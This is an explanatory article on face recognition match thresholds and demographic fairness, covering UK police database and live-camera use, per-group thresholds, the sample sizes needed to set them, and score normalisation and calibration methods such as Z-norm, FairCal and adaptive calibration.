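The best argument for the lower threshold is that nobody should be arrested based on a search alone. Trained operators compare the faces and investigators look for other evidence, which should rule out a wrong candidate. If these checks work, a lower threshold takes some more of officers' time and helps them find more offenders.

The Home Office made this argument when it published the test results. In its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, it said police had reissued training and guidance on the manual safeguards, and that it had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. It has also bought a replacement algorithm. According to the documents Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But it is not known how many people police had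 questioned after a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, accepted there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but said this was "more by luck than design", according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The inspectorate's findings, published in November 2026, weaken the argument considerably. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know a search result was intelligence rather than evidence, and some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the result and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also said the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic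 minorities.

The inspectorate found that users had uploaded blurred images and images containing several faces. Such images make the threshold harder to choose, because a setting that works for clear photographs may miss many correct matches in poor ones. Rejecting unsuitable images before the search would probably reduce the number of correct matches that a stricter threshold misses.

Better checks would reduce the harm from a false match. But Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says police are not logging their use of these searches, so people could wrongly become suspects without knowing why. Without these records, forces also cannot show how often officers catch the algorithm's mistakes. Until they can, it seems unwise to justify a lower threshold by pointing to human review.

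### Live cameras

Police accept a strict threshold more readily when they use live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test their software, NeoFace V4 from the Japanese company NEC. Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition* reported that the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups at a threshold of 0.6. (This setting is not comparable with 0.6 on the Cognitec scale.)

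At a threshold of 0.6, the software would falsely match about one in 6,000 people against a watchlist of 10,000, and one in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000. The rate rises in proportion to the size of the watchlist, as the formula FPIR = N × FMR predicts, and implies an FMR of about one in 60 million. Even at that FMR, a gallery of 19 million would produce a false match in about a quarter of searches for people who aren't in it. A strict threshold is therefore much more practical for a watchlist than for a national database.

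When the laboratory lowered the threshold to 0.58 and 0.56, false positives increased and a significant imbalance appeared, with more Black subjects falsely matched than Asian or White subjects. This is good evidence for choosing a strict threshold, but it does not mean the software distinguishes people equally well in every group at 0.6. At that threshold, false positives may just be too rare for a test of this size to detect a difference. The laboratory's report on the Cognitec algorithm allows for this in its definition of an equitable system, which requires only that differences between groups be absent, not statistically significant, or of no practical importance to the people concerned.

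For someone walking past a camera, the actual risk matters more than whether a ratio is significant. One in 6,000 is a small risk to each person, but Madeleine Stone of Big Brother Watch called it "nothing to boast about" in cities where police scan tens of thousands of people a day. With 30,000 passers-by a day and a watchlist of 10,000, that rate would produce about five false alerts daily. The Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, who says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

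Matches missed because of a strict threshold are also harder to notice with live street cameras. An investigator whose search of the Police National Database returns nothing knows that it produced no lead, but when a camera misses a wanted person walking past, usually nobody notices. This may help explain why police objected to the stricter threshold on the database but welcomed 0.6 for live use.

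Thresholds for live use have since risen. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, says some police systems use 0.6. But the National Physical Laboratory now recommends 0.64 and the Home Office has adopted it, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Forces may still choose a lower setting, but this could bring back the imbalance that appeared at 0.58, so they should first test it on their own cameras.

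It should also consider who is on the watchlist. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls for routine tests for bias from the make-up of watchlists as well as from the technology. As with any gallery, a group that dominates the watchlist will tend to get more false alerts.

Official records make the threshold public for some live deployments. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists a setting of 0.64 for cameras at the port of Holyhead, where a three-day deployment scanned 2,038 faces against a watchlist of 1,942 and produced no alerts. The lack of alerts is weak evidence that the 0.64 setting helped, because even at 0.6 the expected number of false alerts would have been less than 0.1. But the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold they use for the Police National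 Database, where the choice affects thousands of searches a month.

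## A separate threshold for each group

A shared threshold strict enough for the group with the most false matches makes the system miss more true matches in every group. Per-group thresholds could avoid many of these extra misses. The operator picks one target false match rate (FMR) and sets each group's threshold to meet it.

### One standard of evidence

The best argument for setting a separate threshold for each group is that the same similarity score can be strong evidence of identity in one group and weak evidence in another, because the score is not a probability. Forensic scientists express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the score if the two photographs show the same person, divided by its probability if they show different people.

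In the toy example, a score of exactly 4 has a likelihood ratio of 33 in group A. In group B, 4 is halfway between the mean for different people (0.5) and the mean for the same person (7.5), so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the score is no evidence either way. A pair from group B needs a score of 4.5 to reach a likelihood ratio of 33. Thresholds of 4 for group A and 4.5 for group B therefore require equally strong evidence, while a shared threshold of 4 requires weaker evidence for group B.

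*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) estimated the size of this effect in forensic work. The study tested eight algorithms on simulated passport photos, CCTV stills and video of 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups. Geradts converted the scores to likelihood ratios with a single formula for everyone, then with a separate formula for each group. The groups hardly differed on passport photos. On CCTV and video, the single formula made the evidence look about twice as strong as it should for the worst-affected groups, such as Indonesian faces, and too weak for European faces. The groups at the two extremes differed by more than a factor of five.

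Synthetic faces can exaggerate the gap, because an image generator may make the people in some groups look too alike. Using a second generator roughly halved the gap. Geradts therefore repeated the test on two collections of real faces. In one, the extremes were 6 to 15 times apart, depending on the algorithm. In the other, which had better photographs, they were only about twice as far apart as they should have been.

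The same argument could justify much finer divisions. According to *A framework for improving the performance of verification algorithms* (2014), the ideal threshold would be specific to each person, because a given false match rate corresponds to a different score for someone with an unusual face than for someone who looks more average. But with more thresholds, the operator has less data for setting each one.

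### Computing the thresholds

For each group, a tester compares many pairs of different people from that group and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. If the target FMR is one in 10,000 and there are a million scores, the threshold is the hundredth-highest score, because 100 of the million pairs score at or above it. In symbols, let F(s) be the share of the group's different-person scores that are below s, and let α be the target. The threshold t is the score at which

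F(t) = 1 − α

This threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the different-person scores. The calculation does not use same-person scores, so it does not guarantee equal miss rates across groups.

In the toy example, the threshold that meets the target of one in 32,000 is four standard deviations above each group's different-person mean. The thresholds are therefore 0 + 4 = 4 for A and 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 for B.

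| Threshold | FMR, A | FNMR, A | FMR, B | FNMR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for everyone | 0.003% | 0.13% | 0.023% | 0.02% |
| 4.5 for everyone | 0.0003% | 0.62% | 0.003% | 0.13% |
| 4 for A, 4.5 for B | 0.003% | 0.13% | 0.003% | 0.13% |

Separate thresholds equalise both error rates here. But B's rates are the same as with a shared threshold of 4.5, so only A benefits, by having fewer misses. At the passport gate where A makes up 95% of users, 100,000 genuine attempts would produce about 135 misses instead of 600. Compared with NIST's rule, per-group thresholds don't benefit the group with the most false matches, but they do benefit the other groups and anyone who needs to recognise their members.

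Separate thresholds can also make the system more accurate overall. If half of all comparisons come from each group, a shared threshold of about 4.36 gives the same average FMR as the two separate thresholds, but it raises the average miss rate from 0.13% to 0.25%.

These results depend on both of B's means being higher by the same amount. Suppose only B's different-person scores are higher, and its same-person mean is 7, as in group A. B still reaches the target at a threshold of 4.5, but its miss rate rises from 0.13% to 0.62%, while A's stays at 0.13%. *Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems* (2021), a summary of expert opinion, warns that identical false match rates can come with different false non-match rates, and vice versa.

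In this second case, equal false match rates also no longer mean an equal standard of evidence. A score of 4.5 in group B now has a likelihood ratio of about 130, compared with 33 for a score of 4 in group A. To require a likelihood ratio of 33 in both groups, the operator would set B's threshold at about 4.29. B's FMR would then be about one in 13,000, more than twice the target, and its miss rate would be 0.33%. Someone who supports per-group thresholds because of the argument from evidence should prefer 4.29 to 4.5.

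The choice of groups can matter a lot, as the British test of the Police National Database algorithm shows. If the police wanted a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 1% or less for Asian, Black and White subjects, they could keep the threshold at 0.80 for White subjects and raise it to 0.85 for Asian and Black subjects. Compared with using 0.85 for everyone, this would raise the hit rate for White subjects from 96.9% to 98.7% and leave it at 96.8% for Black subjects. The gap between the two groups would grow from 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points.

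If the police also divided people by sex, Black men could stay at 0.80 too and keep their higher hit rate, because the stricter threshold was necessary mainly for Black women.

### Experiments with separate thresholds

The mugshot study by Krishnapriya and colleagues covered 10,350 African Americans and 2,769 white people. The two groups had an FMR of one in 10,000 at different thresholds. The gap between these thresholds was large for VGG, a publicly available algorithm, and smaller for the newer of the two commercial algorithms.

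At these separate thresholds, two algorithms (VGG and the older commercial one) had fewer misses for white people, and the other two had fewer for African Americans. An operator that equalises FMR therefore cannot predict which group will have more misses without testing its own algorithm.

Some of the difference came from the photographs. About 48% of the pictures of African Americans and 57% of those of white people passed an automated check against the international standard for passport photographs, and brightness seemed to be the main reason for the gap. Using only the pictures that passed improved accuracy for both groups and slightly reduced the disadvantage for African Americans with VGG and the older commercial algorithm. Better lighting can reduce misses without adding false matches, which changing the threshold cannot do.

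Robinson, Livitz and colleagues tested per-group thresholds as a remedy in *Face Recognition: Too Bias, or Not Too Bias?* (2020). They built a dataset, Balanced Faces in the Wild, with 25 photographs of each of 800 people. It has 100 people in each of eight groups: Asian, Black, Indian and White women and men. Each group has 30,000 pairs of photographs that show the same person and about 85,000 that show different people. The researchers divided the people into five non-overlapping sets and averaged the results.

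They used an open algorithm called SphereFace. About 85% of its training photographs were of white people. With a shared threshold, false positive rates differed between groups by up to a factor of two. Separate thresholds nearly eliminated these differences. At a target false positive rate of one in 10,000, separate thresholds also raised the average hit rate from 47.4% to 47.9% and narrowed the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest hit rates from 1.7 to 1.0 percentage points.

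However, hit rates rose in all eight groups, which separate thresholds alone cannot explain. A group's hit rate rises only if its threshold falls, which also increases its false matches. If all eight thresholds could fall without pushing the false-match rate above the target, the shared threshold must have been too strict for every group. Part of the gain therefore probably came from how the researchers set the shared threshold. The measurements are also rough, since a rate of one in 10,000 among 85,000 pairs means only eight or nine false matches per group.

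Later work gives little reason to expect a large gain in accuracy. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues write in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) that separate thresholds do not improve a system's overall performance. Geradts likewise found that converting scores separately for each group did not improve the overall quality of the likelihood ratios. Misses would therefore probably fall by less in a real system than in the toy example, where they nearly halved.

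Linghu and colleagues add that most papers still measure accuracy at per-group thresholds, despite the objections described earlier.

### How many comparisons a small group needs

A per-group threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of that group's FMR. By the 3/n rule of thumb used earlier, a tester needs at least 3 million independent comparisons with no false matches to show that a group's FMR is no higher than one in a million.

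Measuring the error rate takes more comparisons. Iyer (2015), a statistician at NIST, explains the "rule of 30", under which a test must produce about 30 errors to estimate the rate to within 30% with 90% confidence. If the error rate is one in a million, that takes about 30 million comparisons. Estimating it to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 386 errors, or 386 million comparisons.

Independent comparisons would use each person only once, so 30 million of them would require 60 million people. Testers instead compare each person with many others. With k people there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 7,747 people are enough for 30 million comparisons. But Iyer warns that the rule of 30 has no mathematical justification when the tester reuses people. Someone whose face resembles many others may account for dozens of false matches, which are better evidence about that person than about the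 group.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, calculated how much this matters. If a test compares G people with one another, the variance of the estimated FMR is

2V / (G(G − 1)) + 4(G − 2)C / (G(G − 1))

Here V is the variance of the result for one pair of people, and C is the covariance between the results for two pairs that share a person. The V term shrinks roughly with the square of the number of people. The C term shrinks only in proportion to that number, and taking more photographs of the same people does not remove it. If the tester ignores C, the confidence interval will usually be too narrow.

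In one simulation, Fogliato and colleagues gave two algorithms the same true FMR and tested them on 50 people with five pictures each. Three of the six confidence interval methods they tried could have led a tester to conclude that one was worse. They consider this problem particularly relevant to tests of small demographic groups.

NIST has enough photographs to make useful estimates. The smallest group in its one-to-many gallery, 10,675 West African women, forms about 57 million pairs. The 100 people in each group of Balanced Faces in the Wild form only 4,950 pairs of people, however many photographs the tester uses. A force or company that recruits a few hundred volunteers therefore cannot reliably set separate thresholds for an FMR of one in a million. A tester would need nearly 390,000 people to have 7,747 in each of the 50 groups in NIST's one-to-one test.

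Small errors in a threshold this far out in the tail have large effects on the FMR. In the toy example, setting the threshold 0.14 standard deviations too low would double an FMR of one in a million. NIST's rule also relies on estimates for each group, but there a safety margin added to the shared threshold protects everyone. With separate thresholds, each group depends on its own estimate, and the estimate for a small minority is likely to be the least certain.

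### Equal false match rates in a search

Even perfect estimates of FMR will not make false alarms equal in a search, because these also depend on who is in the gallery. NIST's formula for a mixed gallery, described earlier in words, is

FPIRᵢ = FMRᵢ₁ × n₁ + FMRᵢ₂ × n₂ + …

Here FMRᵢ₁ is the rate at which a person from group i falsely matches someone from group 1, and n₁ is the number of people from group 1 in the gallery. To predict the number of false positives, the operator multiplies each group's FPIR by the number of searches for people from that group who are not in the gallery and adds the results. Changing the threshold alters the false match rates, but not who is in the gallery or whom the operator searches for.

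In NIST's earlier example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, 1,000 searches for each sex would produce about 200 and 8 false positives. (The exact formula gives about 180 for women.) Now suppose the operator raises the women's threshold until their FMR equals the men's:

| FMR, women | FMR, men | FPIR, women | FPIR, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | 0.008 |
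| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 4 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.008 | 0.008 |

With equal FMRs, men have four times as many false alarms per search as women, because there are four times as many men in the gallery. To equalise FPIR, the operator would have to set the women's FMR at four times the men's.

Whether equal FPIR or equal FMR is fairer depends on whom a false match harms. A live camera puts the passer-by at risk, so equal FPIR seems the better aim. A police database search puts the people in the gallery at risk. If the police run 1,000 searches for each sex at equal FMRs, each woman and each man in the gallery has about a one in 10,000 chance of being a false match. If the women's FMR is four times as high, so is each enrolled woman's risk, and equal FPIR would then be unfair to the women in the gallery. Even at equal FMRs, the men in the gallery would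 face more risk if the police searched for men more often than women.

In *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) tested how the mix of men and women in the gallery affects FPIR. They ran ArcFace, an open algorithm, on mugshots of about 13,000 people from the collection that Krishnapriya and colleagues used. The FMR between women was almost four times the FMR between men, so women had a higher FPIR when the gallery held equal numbers of each sex. When the gallery was 75% men, the two sexes had nearly the same FPIR, and when it was 90% men, men had the higher FPIR. The researchers' formula somewhat overestimated FPIR but closely predicted the ratio between the sexes.

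An operator that wanted equal FPIR would have to recalculate its thresholds whenever the mix of people in the gallery changed. This could be manageable for a stable national database, but it would be harder for watchlists that police assemble for individual deployments.

### How the system would know a person's group

A system at a passport gate could read a traveller's sex, age and nationality from the document, but a street camera has no document to read. Per-group thresholds are therefore easiest to use for verification and hardest for watchlist searches, where unequal false matches matter more.

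The system could avoid this by choosing the threshold according to the group of the person on the watchlist, which the police may already know. In the toy example, it would require a score of 4.5 for a match with anyone from group B and 4 for anyone from group A. Most false matches occur within groups, so passers-by from group B would usually get the protection of the stricter threshold without the camera having to classify them. This would work less well in a population where the groups are less distinct.

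Another option is to estimate the group from the photograph. de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020), in *Fairness in Biometrics*, object that this adds another classification step, with its own errors and possible disparities. Geradts tried using a classifier to assign people in a well-known collection of photographs to groups, but abandoned the attempt after it was right only 54% of the time. Robinson and colleagues, however, used software to estimate the ethnicity of the person in the query photograph and got results similar to those of their main experiment, which assumed the ethnicity was known.

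They assembled their collection by using classifiers to find candidates for each group and then selecting 100 people per group by hand. This may have made the task easier by excluding people who were hard to classify. *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021), a follow-up on the same collection, says that assuming the system knows each person's group is impractical for most uses.

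An imperfect classifier can still help. If it wrongly puts 10% of group B in group A in the toy example, B's average FMR is about 1.6 times the target, compared with seven times under a shared threshold of 4. If it gets 46% wrong, B's average FMR is about four times the target. These are averages, though, and the people it misclassifies still face seven times the target rate. Gender classifiers have performed poorly on Black women, so the people who would benefit most from a stricter threshold may be among the least likely to get it.

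Official records remove the need for a classifier, but they can also contain errors. NIST found that about 0.2% of the people in its gallery had photographs with conflicting records of their sex, because of typing errors or changes in what people reported about themselves. Krishnapriya and colleagues had to correct the records for 92 mugshots.

People of mixed ancestry are a harder problem because they may have no correct label. The operator could use the strictest threshold for anyone it cannot assign to a group. This would give them the same protection against false matches as NIST's shared rule, but also the same additional misses. If this applied to many people, the system would lose much of the advantage of separate thresholds.

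There is also an ethical objection to sorting people by race or sex at all. de Freitas Pereira and Marcel say that demographic-specific thresholds might be unethical because they treat people differently. Geradts also objects to bringing demographic labels into a calculation of evidence, and prefers methods that do not need them. A supporter can reply that a shared threshold already demands stronger evidence for some groups than others. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of unequal treatment, but it does not answer the objection to having officials or software assign people a race. (Whether the law permits such thresholds is a separate question.)

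### Pairs from two groups

The system also needs a rule for comparing two people from different groups. Robinson and colleagues used the threshold for the group of the query photograph. An operator could instead use the stricter of the two groups' thresholds. This should wrongly reject few genuine matches, because if the labels are correct, the two photographs show different people.

The exception is when two photographs of one person have different labels. A stricter threshold makes a miss somewhat more likely, but the photographs can still match. The system would do worse if it refused to compare photographs across groups. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) describes a similar failure in systems that divide their galleries into sections to save time. If the system puts two samples from one person in different sections, it never compares them and cannot find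 the person.

With separate thresholds, a single search can also return a man from group A with a score of 4.2 and reject a man from group B with a score of 4.4, so the investigator sees only the less similar face. That may be correct, since 4.2 in group A is stronger evidence of a match than 4.4 in group B, but an investigator who looked at the raw scores would probably want an explanation.

### Impostors who choose their group

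Standard tests measure FMR with what Mansfield and Wayman call "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own faces as if they were trying to match their own records. A real impostor may look for weaknesses. In the toy example, someone from group B who tries to pass as another member of group B faces a threshold of 4.5. If they get the system to apply group A's threshold of 4 instead, their chance of a match is seven times as high. They might do this by lying about their group, or by using make-up to fool a classifier.

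The operator can prevent this by taking the group from the victim's stored record, which the impostor cannot change. An impostor could still choose a victim from group A, which has the lower threshold. An impostor from group B would gain little by doing so, because false matches between groups are usually much rarer than those within a group. An impostor from group A would face the same FMR as everyone else.

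Someone who wants to avoid being recognised has the opposite incentive and would prefer the group with the stricter threshold. NIST gives the example of a person who is refused a visa and reapplies under another name, hoping a search will not find the earlier application. In the toy example, a member of group A who passed as a member of group B would raise their chance of a miss only from 0.13% to 0.62%, but the increase could be larger with poor photographs.

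### Whether anyone uses separate thresholds

As of December 2026, no vendor or operator appears to have publicly documented a working face recognition system that sets its match threshold by race, sex or place of birth. Drozdowski and colleagues suggested, as future work, thresholds that depend on the demographics of both people in a comparison.

Private use remains possible, since some operators, including British police, keep their settings secret.

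## Score normalisation and calibration

An operator can also correct the scores and keep a single threshold. In the toy example, subtracting 0.5 from every score in group B and leaving the threshold at 4 gives the same decisions as a threshold of 4.5 for B.

Correcting the score lets an investigator directly compare the numbers in a list of candidates. In the earlier example of a man from group A who scores 4.2 and a man from group B who scores 4.4, the correction lowers the second score to 3.9, so the order now reflects the strength of the evidence. The correction can also vary with the individual photograph rather than with the demographic group, so nobody has to record or guess a person's race.

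Rescaling can't remove every gap between groups. Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, distinguish the position of the threshold from the overlap between same-person and different-person scores. Shifting or stretching all of a group's scores together can make up for a badly placed threshold, as in the toy example, but it doesn't change the overlap.

### Why one curve for everyone is not enough

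Calibration turns a score into a probability that the two photographs show the same person. The simplest method fits one rising curve to pairs from all groups. This makes the number easier to read, but it can't change the gap between groups. If the curve g always rises, then

g(s) ≥ g(t) exactly when s ≥ t

A threshold of g(t) on the new scale therefore accepts the same pairs as t did on the old scale, so every group's error rates stay the same.

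The probabilities can also be right overall but wrong for each group. Suppose the toy example has equal numbers of pairs from A and B, and half the pairs in each group show the same person. Across all pairs, a score of 4 means an 84% chance of a match, so a well-fitted curve gives 84%, but the true figure is 97% for A and 50% for B.

Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2021), in *FairCal*, therefore want calibration to hold within each group. For every group i and every probability c, they require

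P(same person | stated probability = c, group = i) = c

Otherwise, they argue, police officers and judges might have a reason to take race into account when they read the number.

Even this probability depends on how common real matches were in the calibration data. The 97% for group A holds only if half of all pairs match. If only one pair in 10,000 were a real match, the same score would mean about a 0.3% chance of a match. An operator that calibrates on a balanced test set would have to adjust the probabilities before using them on a watchlist.

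### Z-norm and T-norm

Two older techniques, borrowed from speaker recognition, correct scores one photograph at a time. They allow for the fact that some faces get fairly high scores against almost everybody. Z-norm works as follows:

1. The system compares the gallery photograph with a cohort, which is a fixed collection of photographs of other people.
2. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those scores.
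3. When a probe arrives, it replaces the raw score s with s′ = (s − μ) / σ.

T-norm does the same with the probe instead of the gallery photograph. In both cases, the corrected score measures how far the pair's original score is from that photograph's usual scores against other people.

With a cohort of four people, one gallery photograph might score 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which gives a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.0707. A second might score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, which gives a mean of 0.2 and the same standard deviation. If a probe scores 0.45 against both photographs, subtracting each mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives corrected scores of 4.95 and 3.54, so only the first is a match at a threshold of 4.

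In *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024) conclude that neither Z-norm nor T-norm improves fairness at strict thresholds. One might expect Z-norm to narrow the gap between groups, because people in a group with elevated scores should have higher cohort means.

One reason is that the cohort mixes demographic groups. Most of a person's cohort scores may come from comparisons with other groups, which usually give low scores, but a false match is most likely with someone from the same group. Suppose that cross-group comparisons in the toy example have a mean score of 0 and that 90% of the cohort comes from group A. A photograph from group B then has a cohort mean of 0.05 instead of 0.5, so Z-norm removes only a tenth of the shift. B's false match rate (FMR) falls from seven times A's to about five times.

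The mean and standard deviation describe the bulk of the scores, while a strict threshold depends on rare scores in the tail. Two groups can have the same mean and standard deviation and still differ in how often photos of two different people get a very high score.

The detailed results are more mixed than the conclusion. Linghu and colleagues tested five networks on VGGFace2, a large public collection of face photographs, at an overall FMR of one in 1,000. For false matches and for misses, they divided the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, then took the square root of the product of the two ratios. Across four ethnic groups, plain Z-norm improved this measure from 3.8 to 1.6 with the weakest network, changed it little with three others, and worsened it from 2.4 to 3.1 with the fifth.

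### Cohorts from the same demographic group

Linghu and colleagues then restricted the cohort to people from the same demographic group as the person in the gallery photograph. In the toy example, this raises B's cohort mean to 0.5 and removes the gap.

They tried this on 28 combinations of network and test set, some divided by sex and others by ethnicity. It improved the combined measure in 27 of them and never reduced the overall hit rate by more than one percentage point. The exception was a network called MagFace on the ethnic groups in VGGFace2, where the measure worsened from 1.8 to 2.2.

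A simpler version calculates one mean and standard deviation for each group in advance, using cohort pairs that show different people. If τ is the threshold on the corrected scale, the rule (s − μᵢ) / σᵢ ≥ τ is the same as

s ≥ μᵢ + τσᵢ

This is equivalent to a per-group threshold. It requires the system to know the enrolled person's group, but not the group of the person in the probe image.

These methods use only different-person scores to choose the correction, which then moves the same-person scores too. With the demographic version of Z-norm, Linghu and colleagues found that the gap in false matches shrank while the gap in misses grew. They therefore tried two methods that use both kinds of score. One fits a separate calibration curve for each group. The other calculates

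s′ = F_same(s) + F_diff(s) − 1

where F_same and F_diff are the estimated shares of the group's same-person and different-person scores below s. Both were less reliable than demographic Z-norm. With a strong network on randomly chosen pairs, the second method worsened the combined measure from 2.3 to 6.7.

### Methods that need no demographic labels

In *Post-comparison mitigation of demographic bias in face recognition using fair score normalization*, Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020) group people by the templates the network produces, on the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. In training, an algorithm sorts the templates into 100 clusters of similar faces. The researchers then find the threshold that gives each cluster an FMR of one in 1,000, along with a global threshold.

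To compare photographs i and j, the system looks up their clusters and calculates

s′ = s − ½[(tᵢ − t) + (tⱼ − t)]

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the cluster thresholds and t is the global one. Suppose the global threshold is 0.6, both photographs belong to a cluster with a threshold of 0.3, and their score is 0.4. The corrected score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so a pair that the system would have rejected becomes a match. In a cluster whose members look alike to the network, the local threshold is high and the correction lowers the score.

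On one collection of photographs, the cluster thresholds ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Terhörst and colleagues report that the method reduced the spread in miss rates between men and women by up to 82.7% and improved overall accuracy. Later tests were less favourable. When Linghu and colleagues applied the method to their weakest network on a difficult set of lookalikes, the hit rate fell from 24% to 2%.

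FairCal also starts with clusters, but fits a calibration curve in each one instead of a threshold. Each cluster's curve uses every calibration pair with at least one photograph in that cluster. For a new pair, the system uses a single curve if both photographs fall in the same cluster, and otherwise takes a weighted average of the probabilities from the two clusters' curves. An operator can then choose any threshold on the probability scale, whereas fair score normalisation requires recomputing the cluster thresholds for a new target FMR.

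Salvador and colleagues found that, at an overall false match rate of 5%, their uncorrected system was 15 times as likely to falsely match Black people as white people. FairCal reduced this ratio to 1.2. But a false match rate of 5% is far too high for almost any real use.

Clusters have hard borders, so two very similar faces can receive different corrections if they fall on opposite sides of one. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, replace the clusters with a correction that varies continuously. They take the midpoint m of the two templates, which indicates where the pair lies among all faces, and train a small model to predict the probability of a match from m and the score. The simplest version, AC-Linear, is

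p = σ(w · m + as + b)

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability, and w, a and b are learned from labelled pairs. (The labels say only whether the two photographs show the same person.) Two pairs with the same score can therefore get different probabilities, which a single rising curve does not allow.

A second version, AC-Density, starts with a single curve for everyone and adds a correction that depends on the score, the midpoint, and the midpoint's average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data. That distance is larger in sparse regions, where the network has probably seen fewer similar faces.

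### The 2026 comparison

Brown and Russell compared these methods on three sets of photographs. Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW) has 24,000 pairs from four groups labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) is the collection that Robinson and colleagues built to test per-group thresholds. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is an older benchmark with 6,000 pairs. The main results use three networks, ArcFace R100, AdaFace and MagFace. Here are some of the hit rates at an overall FMR of one in 1,000:

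| Method | RFW, ArcFace | RFW, AdaFace | RFW, MagFace | BFW, ArcFace | LFW, ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.7% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 87.8% | 62.9% |
| Per-group thresholds | 63.9% | 74.1% | 52.1% | 87.9% | 64.1% |
| Demographic Z-norm | 62.6% | 73.2% | 51.7% | 87.8% | 61.4% |
| Fair score normalisation | 58.7% | 66.4% | 50.1% | 87.7% | 51.6% |
| FairCal | 65.9% | 71.8% | 52.2% | 87.9% | 66.9% |
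| AC-Linear | 63.7% | 70.7% | 50.4% | 87.0% | 69.8% |
| AC-Density | 64.9% | 72.4% | 46.6% | 87.9% | 62.5% |

No method is best in every test, and most of them perform almost the same on BFW. Hit rates on RFW are low partly because its different-person pairs were chosen to look alike. When Linghu and colleagues replaced these with random pairs of the same ethnicity and sex, one network's hit rate rose from 63% to 90%.

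The RFW figures are also very noisy. Brown and Russell divided the pairs into ten folds and tested on one at a time. Each fold has about 1,200 pairs of different people, so an FMR of one in 1,000 allows about one false match per fold across all four groups. AC-Density's hit rate with ArcFace had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points between folds, so its three-point lead over the uncorrected scores may be luck.

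Brown and Russell may have put two of the older methods, per-group thresholds and fair score normalisation, at a disadvantage by setting them for an FMR of 5% and then testing them at 0.1%. A correction that aligns two groups' score distributions at 5% may not align their tails. Terhörst and colleagues had used 0.1% in their own work.

Some of the gains on LFW may come from poorly prepared images. For one ArcFace network, aligning the faces properly before computing the templates raised ordinary accuracy from 82% to 99%. AC-Linear added three percentage points before this change and nothing after it.

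Hit rates do not show whether a method narrows the gap in false matches, which is the main problem in NIST's tests. Brown and Russell give these gaps in an appendix. BFW has many more pairs than RFW, so its figures are more reliable. With ArcFace R100, the gaps between groups on BFW, in percentage points, were:

| Method | FMR gap at an overall FMR of 1 in 100 | FMR gap at 1 in 1,000 | Hit rate gap at 1 in 1,000 |
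|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.87 | 0.26 | 14.8 |
| Per-group thresholds | 1.18 | 0.21 | 16.4 |
| Demographic Z-norm | 1.05 | 0.18 | 17.5 |
| Fair score normalisation | 1.49 | 0.22 | 15.9 |
| FairCal | 1.57 | 0.25 | 15.5 |
| AC-Linear | 1.74 | 0.23 | 14.2 |
| AC-Density | 1.90 | 0.28 | 14.1 |

The two methods that use group labels narrowed the gap in false match rates most but widened the gap in hit rates. AC-Density did the reverse. It is designed to give accurate probabilities, which do not generally produce equal false match rates. An operator mainly worried about false matches would therefore have little reason to choose AC-Density over FairCal, even though AC-Density ranks pairs more accurately in many of the tests.

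AC-Density also had some bad results on RFW. With MagFace, the hit rate of the worst-served group fell from 44.5% to 39.0%. With ArcFace, that group's hit rate hardly changed, but the gap between the best and worst groups grew from 10 to 18 percentage points. AC-Linear avoided both problems. A third version, which uses a neural network with about 527,000 parameters, did very badly on the small LFW set, where the hit rate with AdaFace fell from 89% to 47%.

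The new method also needs enough calibration data from each group. When Brown and Russell removed 95% of the African pairs from the calibration data, AC-Linear and AC-Density still ranked African pairs better than a single curve did, but their probabilities were less accurate. A company with few photographs of a minority group could therefore make the probabilities for that group less accurate by using the method.

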